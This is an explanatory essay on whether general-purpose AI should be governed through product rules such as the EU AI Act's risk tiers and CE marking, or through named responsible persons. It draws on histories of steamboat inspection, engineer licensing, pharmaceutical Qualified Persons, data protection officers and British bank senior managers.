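# Regulating AI products versus naming responsible persons for general-purpose AI

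## What is the difference between regulating a thing and naming a responsible person?

Governments that want to control a dangerous technology usually write one of two kinds of rule. They can regulate the thing itself, so that a company may sell a lift or a pacemaker only if the product meets set requirements, which are stricter for more dangerous products. Or they can require a named, qualified person to answer for how people make or use the thing. This is why hospitals need licensed doctors and British banks need regulator-approved executives. Many industries are subject to both kinds of rule.

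General-purpose AI models, the large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are hard to regulate either as products or by naming a responsible person. The company that builds such a model cannot know everything others will do with it, and those others often connect it to further AI products they do not control. The European Union relied mainly on product rules in its 2024 AI Act, which governs AI across the member states. Some American writers would rather put the duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models.

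### Rules that attach to a product

Artifact regulation sets requirements that a product must meet before and after sale. The EU regulates much of its trade in goods this way. A manufacturer analyses the risks of its product, identifies the EU rules that cover it, and shows that it complies through a conformity assessment. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guide for businesses, the assessment covers both design and production, and a manufacturer that subcontracts either stage must still make sure the assessment is done.

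The manufacturer may assess some products entirely on its own, but for others it must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for that type of product. The easiest way to pass is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification from one of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, because the law then presumes that the product complies. Standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow them has more to explain in its technical file. After the assessment, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and sells it without needing permission from a central EU body, as the European Union's *CE marking* explains. National authorities may check the product later and demand the file.

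A risk tier is a legal class that sets how strict the rules for a product are. The AI Act has four (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk), and the heaviest product requirements fall on high-risk systems. A system's tier usually depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system in the course of their work or business.

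Two similar pieces of software can therefore fall into different tiers. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, even though both might analyze the same bank statements. The European Commission draws a similar distinction in health care. A public authority's system that invites people to a preventive screening is high-risk if it also judges whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that category, subject to a condition on how the authority uses its output.

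After the sale, the provider of an AI system still has to collect information from its use and correct faults. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain, and a recall takes back or disables one that deployers already have. The Act calls a later change a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a paper on how to classify robots and AI agents, points out that product safety law presumes a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product.

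### Four kinds of responsible person

A responsible person is a named individual whom the law requires an organisation to appoint and who has legal duties in that role. The label covers jobs with very different powers, and people often stretch it to include those who hold a licence in their own right.

Licensed professionals are a familiar example of naming a responsible person. Doctors, lawyers and airline pilots may work only with a licence, and the body that grants it can take it away. The licence belongs to the individual, who keeps it when changing employers. Within its limits the professional decides case by case, so lawmakers do not have to foresee every patient or flight.

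The signing expert's decisive power is to release a product or hold it back. Engineers who sign the drawings for a bridge have this power, as do Qualified Persons in the European medicines industry. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a guideline on good manufacturing practice, prohibits the sale of any batch of a medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. Until then the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine. Qualified Persons must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and must record each certification in a register. They can leave much of the checking to trained staff or outside parties. Where several factories make one medicine, their Qualified Persons can divide the responsibility if a formal document sets out who answers for what. The company that holds the marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell the medicine, remains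 ultimately responsible for its safety, quality and efficacy.

An internal watchdog observes and advises but does not run anything. The best-known example is the data protection officer, which the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires of public authorities and of organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data. The officer advises the organisation on its legal obligations, monitors whether it meets them, and is the contact point for the regulator. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. But the officer has little power. According to the legal guide *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, the officer is not responsible for data protection and cannot issue instructions. The organisation that processes the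 data still has to comply.

With the accountable executive the position is nearly reversed, because this person has real power over the business and can pay for its failures. The British rules for banks are the standard example. The regulator must approve the people who hold the top posts, among them the chief executive, the chief finance officer, the chair and whoever runs operations and technology. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), the current guidance from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct under the "Duty of Responsibility" when four things are true:

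- the person is or was a senior manager at the firm;
- the firm broke a relevant regulatory requirement, or is still breaking it;
- the person was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

The regulator has to prove all four. The last, the "reasonable steps" standard, is the most difficult. A manager can point to steps such as reviewing the business area on taking up the post, keeping sensible control over delegated work, getting outside expert advice, or regularly questioning figures reported by subordinates. The Prudential Regulation Authority has committed to judging these steps by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. It can also find more than one manager responsible for the same breach.

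### Duties on a company

All four of these people differ from a company that owes a duty in its own name. A rule can mention people and still put the duty on the company. For example, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Those people receive the task from their employer, and if the employer gives it to someone with no training, the employer has broken the rule.

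Companies carry most of the duties in artifact regulation too, but only because they sell or use a particular product. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of what it is or does, regardless of the product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest AI developers, with annual spending on AI research or computing as one possible trigger.

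### Four points of comparison

Artifact regulation and responsible-person rules differ in what triggers the duty, who bears it, when control happens, and what the sanction is.

Artifact regulation applies to products with certain purposes. A software company that sells a credit-scoring system and a spelling checker has far more legal duties for the credit-scoring system. Rules on responsible persons apply to certain activities or posts. A British bank needs an approved chief executive whatever kinds of loan it offers, and a new kind of loan does not require a new legal category.

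Product regulation places duties on whoever makes, sells or uses the product, nearly always a company, while the other approach places them on a named individual. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects to approve only individuals for senior posts, not companies or partnerships, because it wants to establish that someone with the right skills, experience and character is accountable for each post. Naming a person seldom relieves the company of liability, however, and medicine makers and banks both stay liable alongside their Qualified Persons and senior managers.

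The two approaches also differ in timing. Artifact regulation happens mostly before sale, when the manufacturer assesses the design and its production, and it relies on the product changing little afterwards. Monitoring and recall catch what the assessment missed. A responsible person is usually checked on entering the role, exercises judgment for as long as the work continues, and may face an inquiry after something goes wrong. The Qualified Person is a mixed case, because a person judges every batch before sale.

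Sanctions under artifact regulation affect the product and the company's money. An authority can have the product taken off the market, and *Article 99* of the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover for prohibited practices. For providers of general-purpose models, the ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. When the law names a responsible person, sanctions can threaten their livelihood. A professional can lose their licence, and a British senior manager risks a large personal fine or a ban from the role, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's guide *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. The data protection officer is an exception, because the law protects the officer from punishment by the employer for doing the job.

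### Models, systems and agents

Most of the AI that regulators dealt with before ChatGPT did one job. To build a credit-scoring model, a developer collects records of past loans, trains the model to predict which borrowers repaid, and tests it on records held back from the training. Developer and customer both know the purpose from the start. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Its developer trains it without a particular job in mind, largely by self-supervision. For a language model, this means hiding words in an enormous body of text and having the model fill them in.

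Another firm can then adapt the finished model by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on a smaller set of examples) or by writing instructions for it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this firm need not know how the developer built the model. The developer also need not know what the firm is adapting it for.

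An AI system is the working product built around a model. The Act defines it broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. In practice, a system adds further parts to a model, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and its model is one of its components.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment service, with little human involvement in each step. The Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the official view that the Act's definitions of AI system and general-purpose model cover them, so the rules for both apply. The rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, and for some systems from August 2028. Agentic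 composition means building a working system out of several agents, models and tools, often from different firms. "Agentic AI" sometimes has roughly this meaning, though the Commission notes that usage has not settled.

The same model can be harmless in one of these products and dangerous in another because the harm depends on who relies on the output and for what. A plausible detail that a model invents is harmless in a children's story, but in a legal brief it may be a court case that never happened, which hurts the client. Wang and colleagues list different worries for each use of the same model: discrimination in lending, unsuitable material in stories for children, leaks of confidential information in legal drafting, and security holes in computer code. The uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues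 consider poor guides to the harm in any one use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the abilities and risks of advanced systems come increasingly from the software attached to a model and the computing power used to run it. A model with no tools can at most write a message about a bank transfer, but an agent with access to the account can make the transfer. Other dangers come more from the model itself. If a model can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, every product built on it may have that ability too unless one of the firms involved blocks it.

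### A loan that passes through four firms

A hypothetical bank lends to consumers in Britain and the European Union and handles loan applications with an AI agent it bought from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer, wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the bank's customer records, and markets it as a tool for processing consumer loans. The developer sells access to the same model to thousands of other businesses and had no part in designing the agent.

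An applicant sends in a form, three payslips and some bank statements. The agent reads them and passes the documents to a second agent, which checks whether they are genuine. A fourth firm runs this second agent and also sells its services to landlords and employers. The vendor arranged the connection, and the bank has no contract with the fourth firm.

The document-checking agent sends back a short verdict, for instance that one payslip has probably been altered. The bank's agent weighs the verdict together with the applicant's income and credit history, and recommends granting or refusing the loan. A loan officer reads the recommendation with a summary of the reasons, and accepts or overrules it. The officer does not see the messages between the two agents.

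## How did product regulation develop, and what must it know in advance?

American safety regulation began with steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. In about thirty years from 1816, boilers blew up on 185 boats on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to *The Future Of An Explosion*, a popular history in Invention & Technology. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded just above Cincinnati, and counts of the dead range from 136 to more than 180. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

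### Boilers and the people who ran them

Under the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), federal judges appointed inspectors when a boat's owner or master asked. The owner paid the inspector five dollars to examine the hull and five more for the boilers. Congress set no test for a sound boiler beyond the inspector's opinion that it was fit for use. Owners had to employ skilled engineers. Congress relied on fear of the courts to make everyone careful. If negligence on board caused a death, the person at fault faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, a boiler explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise.

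*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why this failed. Captains chose the inspectors least likely to find fault, and inspectors competed for the fees. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for simple carelessness. Federal prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in ten years and won nine, and six of those nine penalties were later cut or cancelled. In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate that no safety device on the market would solve the problem. He mainly recommended training engineers and licensing them after a strict examination, as the army did with its doctors, because an incompetent engineer could kill many more people at once than an incompetent doctor.

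By then people also knew more about boilers. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had used federal money to find out why they burst, partly by blowing them up in an abandoned quarry. Its testers found that raising the pressure slowly could cause an equally deadly explosion, although western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. They also tested how heat weakened iron and copper, which gave lawmakers specific requirements they could write into law. Congress ignored nearly all of these findings in 1838.

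In 1852 the U.S. Congress set much more detailed safety rules for passenger steamers. Inspectors now had to test each boiler before its first use and every year afterwards, by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. A high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler. Makers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors, who now drew a salary, certified under oath that the boat was safe on the waters named in the owner's application.

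Congress had required owners to have their boats inspected since 1838. In 1852 it added pressure tests and the licensing of engineers and pilots, and put the same inspectors in charge of both. Before licensing an engineer, the inspectors had to satisfy themselves about the engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience. The licence lasted one year, and they could revoke it for negligence. Anyone who employed an unlicensed engineer, or worked as one, forfeited a hundred dollars. Licensed engineers and pilots also had to report defects in their own boats to the inspectors or lose their licences.

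The tests and the licences served different purposes. A pressure test shows how much the boiler can withstand on the day of the test, but not whether the engineer will later let the water run low or hold down the safety valve during a race. Congress also made it an offence to do either.

### What happened to the death toll

The Treasury reported in 1857 that steamboat accidents had killed 1,571 people in the five years before the act, and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw believes that the act saved lives but distrusts this comparison. The earlier total came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* puts the deaths between 1847 and 1852 at more than 700, less than half the Treasury's figure.

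In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi rebuilt the record for the western rivers from shipping directories and estimated how far people had travelled. Multiplying their death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 900 deaths from boiler explosions in 1848–1852 and about 230 in 1853–1857, although traffic had grown by almost half. The toll then rose to about 350 in the three years 1858–1860.

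Steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s, well before any federal rule. Langlois and colleagues point to glass water gauges and better pumps, which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Ownership had also become more concentrated, which gave owners more reason to watch the crew. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act, but they did find one from the 1852 act. Based on the earlier trend, they would have expected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the expected rate had fallen to 0.0037, and the actual rate was 0.0022.

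Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests, but their statistics can't really support that. They compare the years before and after the act, and the tests and the licences started on the same day. They also concede that something else may have changed at about the same time.

### From the boiler code to the CE mark

The steamboat acts did not cover factories. In March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, and ASME followed in 1915 with a code that any state could adopt. The code grew from 114 small pages in its first edition to over 16,000 in 2001, by which time 49 of the 50 states had written parts of it into law, according to an ASME history of the code. Volunteers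 from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies wrote the technical rules, and the states made them compulsory.

Congress introduced risk tiers for medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had injured thousands of women. Class I covers simple devices such as tongue depressors, whose makers must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), follow good manufacturing practice and label the product properly. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet requirements specific to their type. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could do serious harm, such as replacement heart valves, which need FDA approval before sale. A new device starts in Class III unless its maker shows it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or persuades the FDA to put it in a lower class. The FDA judges a device's safety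 and effectiveness for the uses on its label.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, use the term "approval regulation" for the strictest part of this system, in which the regulator makes the company run tests and uses the results to decide whether the product may be sold. The CE mark does not require such a decision from a regulator.

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to write the technical details of each product into law, with the agreement of every government. This could take ten years for a single type of product. In 1985 ministers adopted the "New Approach", under which Community law would state only the safety goals that a product must meet, called essential requirements, and the European standards organisations would work out the details. The first law of this kind, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels such as tanks for compressed air.

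The EU tidied up the system in 2008 with a common set of definitions, a menu of assessment procedures for later laws, and stronger rules on accreditation and market checks. This is the New Legislative Framework, and the AI Act is one of the laws built on it. The Commission explains the framework in a handbook, the *Blue Guide*, last revised in 2022. Only the legislation has legal force, as BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* stresses.

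### How a pressure cooker gets its CE mark

Pressure equipment is on the list of CE-marked goods in ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), along with toys, machinery and drones. A household pressure cooker is a small boiler with a lid, and it goes through the whole procedure:

1. The manufacturer states the intended purpose: cooking food at home, on certain kinds of hob, up to a maximum pressure.
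2. The manufacturer works out the class. EU law sorts pressure equipment into categories mainly by pressure, volume and contents. A household cooker would fall into the lowest category by size, but the law makes an exception and requires a stricter check of its design.
3. The manufacturer compares the design with the essential requirements. The pot must withstand the pressure with a margin to spare, something must stop the pressure from rising too far, and the user must not be able to open the lid while the pot is under pressure.
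4. The manufacturer usually follows the harmonised standard for household pressure cookers, which turns these goals into particular tests and gives the presumption of compliance.
5. Conformity assessment comes next. Because of the exception for cookers, a notified body has to be involved in checking the design. The manufacturer tests the product, keeps the results in a technical file and signs a declaration that the cooker complies.
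6. The manufacturer puts on the CE mark and starts selling.
7. National authorities can take cookers from the shops, test them and ask for the file. If they find a dangerous fault, they can order a recall.

The order of the steps matters because the maker needs to know the purpose to work out the class, and the class to choose the tests. A mistake about the purpose in step 1 therefore carries through to the mark in step 6. Only surveillance could catch it, and that happens after people own the cookers.

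### What the maker and the regulator have to know

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA can do its job because it can identify the product and the company behind it, knows how to measure most of the risks, and can see that the tests are taking place. The European procedure depends on much the same conditions, though it leaves more of the testing to the manufacturer. Four of its assumptions matter most for what follows, and a pressure cooker meets all of them.

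Product regulation needs a product's purpose to be stable. A cooker's purpose is obvious from its shape, and buyers rarely want it for anything except cooking, so its maker can test it with water and beans on a kitchen hob and expect the results to hold for nearly every customer. Steamboat inspectors also relied on a stable use when they certified a boat for particular waters, because a hull that was safe on the Ohio might not be safe on Lake Erie.

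Product regulation also needs an identifiable maker who controls the design. The company that makes a pressure cooker chooses the steel, the valve and the seal, or buys them to its own specification, and puts its name on the pot. If the seals fail, the authorities know whom to order to recall it. For the same reason, Congress required manufacturers in 1852 to stamp their names on boiler plates. Carpenter and Ezell observe that regulators generally know which companies are developing medicines, because development costs so much and patents are worth so much.

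Foreseeing misuse is harder, and the maker has to do it before the first sale. EU rules on pressure equipment require manufacturers to design against misuse that they know of or can clearly foresee, and to warn against it where design can't prevent it. Manufacturers know that people overfill pressure cookers, let food clog the valve and try to force the lid open too early, because people have been cooking under pressure, and having accidents, since Denis Papin built his "digester" in 1679. Drug regulators have similar experience. Carpenter and Ezell note that many medicines strain the liver, so regulators know to look for liver damage and have good statistics for it. Before the Franklin Institute's experiments, nobody had that kind of knowledge about boilers, and legislators who required a test would have had to guess which one.

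The last assumption is that the product stays the same after testing. A notified body examines one design, and the factory then makes 50,000 copies that behave alike. Seals wear out, but slowly and in a way that the instructions can cover. But heat and river mud constantly damaged steamboat boilers, so Congress required a new test every year and a licensed engineer on board between tests.

### Altered products and off-label use

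These assumptions had begun to prove unreliable long before anyone applied them to AI. In April 1865 the steamer *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Its legal limit was 376 passengers. Voulgaris also describes a damaged boiler that was repaired hurriedly and inadequately at Vicksburg because the captain wanted to leave. Some estimates put the dead at 1,800. Any inspection of the boat had assumed a sound boiler and a passenger load within the legal limit.

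EU law deals with altered products by asking whether the alteration has made a new one. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) describes the three-part test in the 2022 *Blue Guide*. A product counts as new if (1) the change affects its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, (2) the change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, and (3) someone then supplies the product to others or, under some laws, puts it into use. A new product needs a fresh assessment. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules* explains that whoever made the change takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, including the technical documents and the CE mark. Ordinary maintenance usually doesn't make a product new.

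Suppose a small firm buys pressure cookers, fits valves that open at a higher pressure and sells the pots to tattoo studios as sterilisers. Because the firm has changed the purpose, raised the risk and is selling the result, it becomes the manufacturer and must start again at step 1. Fitting a new seal from the original maker would not make it the manufacturer. This rule works well for pots because alterations are rare, made by hand and usually visible.

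Software made product regulation much harder, because a manufacturer can change a product that is already in the customer's house several times a year without touching it. ICAEW names software updates among the reasons for the 2022 revision of the *Blue Guide*, which treats an update like maintenance as long as it does not affect the product's compliance. So the manufacturer normally has to judge every update, and would also have to pay for a new assessment. American medical device makers also usually make the first judgment themselves. They must go back to the FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major difference to the intended use.

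Off-label use is a different problem because the product stays the same and only its use changes. American law lets doctors use a legally sold device for any condition they think it suits, just as they can prescribe a medicine for an illness that isn't on its label. The manufacturer generally may not advertise the device for off-label uses. In the 2000s, for example, doctors routinely treated patients' leg arteries with stents (small tubes that hold a passage open) that the FDA had cleared only for blocked bile ducts.

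Congress deliberately left this to doctors, since the FDA could not assess every device for every patient who might benefit. Doctors can also see the patient, and they risk their licence if they are reckless. The arrangement depends on having someone like this at the point of use. A patient with a blocked leg artery could learn very little about the stent from the FDA's clearance, and had to rely on the doctor's judgment and on whatever studies other doctors had published.

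## How did rules that name a responsible person develop, and what do they depend on?

*Professional Regulation*, a history from the National Society of Professional Engineers, traces licensing back to 1140, when the Norman king Roger ordered doctors to prove their competence before treating the public. Congress licensed steamboat engineers in 1852. Since 1907 lawmakers have also written rules that name a responsible person in engineering, drug manufacturing, data processing and banking. The powers and penalties differ widely, mostly because each regime began as a response to a different concern.

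### Engineers and their seals

In 1907, Wyoming became the first American state to license engineers in general. Prospectors and developers rushing to claim water for irrigation had to file maps of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, found that many of the mapmakers had no training, and their mistakes made it hard for his office to supervise the distribution of water. He and several colleagues drafted a law requiring anyone who presented themselves to the public as an engineer or land surveyor to register with a state board of examiners.

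*Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers, traces the problem to mining permits instead. Either way, the state was relying on technical documents drawn up by people who weren't competent to do so. Charles Bellamy passed the board's test and received the first licence that August. Johnston later reported that the maps and plans had improved, though he was not a neutral judge of his own law. By 1950 every state had some kind of licensing law for engineers.

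The Texas legislature set up a board to license engineers in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London that March. A faulty gas connection caused the explosion, which killed an estimated 298 people, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an entry in an archive database. Many Texans thought poor engineering was partly to blame and wanted the state to register engineers. The board didn't require an examination until 1992. Before then, it judged applicants on education and experience alone, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' own history. Applicants now need a suitable degree, passes in two examinations, at least four years of practice and good character.

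An engineer's seal links a design to a named person. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the Texas Occupations Code, requires engineers to seal any plan or specification they issue for a project in the state. Public officials who enforce engineering laws may accept only sealed plans. If an engineer refuses to seal a plan, the developer therefore has to change it or find another licensed engineer willing to take the risk.

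The board's *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026) allow engineers to seal only work that they did or directly supervised, apart from published standards they have reviewed and chosen to use. They take full professional responsibility for whatever they seal. When several engineers work on one plan, each seals it and notes which part is theirs. An engineer who alters someone else's design has to notify the original engineer, seal the alteration, and answer for its effect on the rest of the design. These rules let an investigator who finds a cracked beam work out who was responsible for it.

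The Texas Administrative Code suggests revoking an engineer's licence and imposing a $5,000 penalty for knowingly sealing dangerous work. For sealing work that the engineer neither did nor supervised, it suggests only a reprimand and a $1,500 penalty. This seems lenient, because an engineer who stamps strangers' drawings for a fee can't vouch for them, and people can't rely on the seal if engineers do this often.

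### Engineers who don't need a licence

Most American engineers have no licence. NSPE puts the number of licensed engineers at more than 500,000, about 28% of the profession. Many of the others work for companies under the industrial exemption.

Companies began to campaign for exemptions from engineering licensing in about 1940, according to *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, an opinion article in the trade magazine *Machine Design*. They offered to accept liability for their engineers' mistakes. Texas exempted employees of private industry in 1965, mainly because industry found the licence requirement too restrictive. Bracken, a Florida engineer, lists similar exemptions in his state for manufacturers, utilities, the aerospace and defence industries, and government.

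The Texas exemption now covers the design and production of whatever a company manufactures, and the legislature has specified that this includes software. A company can therefore sell a program, and presumably an AI model, that no licensed engineer has approved. However, the board may require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products if public safety makes this necessary.

Engineering societies disagree about the exemption. NSPE (2014) wants states to phase it out and to license everyone in charge of engineering work that could affect public safety. ASME (2014) supports the exemption, arguing that compulsory licences would burden engineers and companies without making the public any safer. It also says engineers have trouble using one state's licence in another, and that it would reconsider its position if most licensing boards fixed this.

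The main question is whether a company's liability protects the public as effectively as an engineer who can refuse to sign. The Machine Design article casts doubt on this, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which 346 people died. But the Federal Aviation Administration had already authorised Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, so having qualified people on staff was evidently not enough. Michael Hernke, an engineer from Arkansas, gets closer to the problem in a letter to NSPE, where he points out that a company can still sell a defective product after an engineer without the final say objects or even resigns.

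Elden points out in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that American employers can generally dismiss an engineer for any reason or none. Elden wants licensing boards to have the power to help engineers who risk their jobs to protect the public. Abolishing the exemption would give more engineers a seal to withhold, but would not stop their employers from replacing them.

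### The Qualified Person in a medicine factory

European medicines law began as a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1965 the European Community prohibited the sale of medicines that no member state had authorised. In 1975 it addressed how factories made medicines and created the post of Qualified Person.

The 1975 rules were partly a trade measure. Governments wanted to stop retesting the same medicine each time it crossed a border, but this was only reasonable if they could trust the person who had checked it at the factory. They therefore agreed on minimum qualifications for that person, known as the Qualified Person. A batch could then travel between member states with a control report signed by the Qualified Person, and the receiving country would not repeat the tests.

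The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) brought the older medicines laws together and kept the post of Qualified Person. A company must have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal to get a manufacturing licence. Licence holders who have the qualifications can do the job themselves. A Qualified Person normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a similar subject, and two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer.

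Qualified Persons must ensure that the factory made and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's authorisation require. They certify each batch in a register that must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. A batch from outside the EU also needs a full laboratory analysis in a member state, unless an EU agreement with the exporting country makes this unnecessary.

A Qualified Person decides whether to release each batch of a medicine, unlike a notified body, which approves a single design. The Qualified Person can release Monday's tablets and hold back Tuesday's because somebody didn't clean the machine properly.

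Under the directive, member states must ensure that Qualified Persons fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by placing them under a professional code of conduct. Member states may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Further penalties depend on national law.

The directive doesn't protect Qualified Persons from dismissal, although many of them are employed by the manufacturer whose medicines they check. They still have some bargaining power, because a manufacturer that sacks one for rejecting a batch can't sell that batch until another Qualified Person certifies it, and that person would have to ask why the last one refused.

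### The data protection officer

West Germany passed its federal data protection law in 1977, when people were worried about the large computer files that governments and companies were building on them. The government couldn't inspect every company with a computer, so lawmakers made companies monitor their own compliance. Any company with at least five employees permanently engaged in automated processing of personal data had to appoint a data protection officer with the necessary expertise and reliability. The officer reported directly to management, which could not dictate how the officer applied that expertise or penalise the officer for applying it.

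The law firm Alston & Bird noted that data protection officers had been part of German law for decades but could be new to American multinationals when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended the role across the EU. Article 37 determines which organisations need an officer, and individual countries may require others to appoint one. Germany, for example, has its own threshold based on the number of employees, which it raised to 20 in 2019. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, encouraged other organisations to appoint an officer voluntarily.

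Under Article 38, the organisation must involve officers early in everything that concerns personal data, give them access to the data and its processing operations, and allow them to report to the highest level of management. Officers may have another job in the organisation as long as it doesn't create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an officer at the chip maker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council. It ruled that an officer's other duties may not include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

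Article 39 lists the officer's tasks, which include advising on impact assessments, the studies that organisations must carry out before particularly risky processing. None of the tasks includes a power to stop anything. If a retailer wants to track customers' phones as they move around its shops, the officer can advise against it, but the management can go ahead anyway. Regulators recommend that organisations write down their reasons for overruling the officer, which gives investigators a record to check later.

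The Article 29 Working Party makes clear that if the tracking is illegal, the retailer pays the fine, not the officer. An organisation that fails to appoint a required officer can also be fined.

The EU's ban on punishing data protection officers for doing their job covers even the threat of a penalty, according to Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body*. Employers can still dismiss an officer for other reasons, such as theft. German law is stricter and requires serious grounds for dismissing an officer whom the company is legally required to have. The German manufacturer Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018 because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. The officer sued, and in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law permits the stricter German protection, provided that a company can still remove an officer who is no longer fit for the role.

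### Senior managers in British banks

The British regime for bank executives came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Taxpayers had rescued several large banks, but the regulator found it very difficult to punish the people who had run them, because it had to show that a particular executive was personally at fault and committees had made many of the important decisions. In 2012 it fined Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at the failed bank HBOS, £500,000. He was the only senior HBOS executive it had fined by the time Parliament investigated.

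That investigation began in 2012, after the discovery that bankers had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It recommended that banks assign the most important responsibilities to named individuals in advance. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2013, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. It expanded to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

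The statement of responsibilities makes it harder for a manager to claim ignorance. A bank must submit one with each application for a manager's approval and revise it when the manager's responsibilities change significantly. It describes the parts of the business the manager runs and any duties the manager holds that regulators require the bank to assign to someone, such as defending the bank against financial crime. The bank must also map how responsibilities are divided among its managers, so that regulators can see any area for which nobody is responsible.

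Parliament's original version, in the 2013 act, was much tougher. When a bank broke a rule, the manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government abandoned this reversal of the burden of proof before it took effect, and in 2016 Parliament replaced it with the present duty of responsibility.

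If a bank's payment system upgrade fails and customers can't use their accounts for a week, the statement of responsibilities shows which manager was in charge of technology, but not whether that manager is at fault. The regulator would want to know whether the manager asked for test results before the launch, gave the work to competent people, and questioned reports that all was well when the contractor had missed three deadlines. A manager who asked sensible questions and received false answers may have taken reasonable steps, but one who never asked probably didn't.

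Besides fines and bans, there has been a criminal offence since 2016 for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

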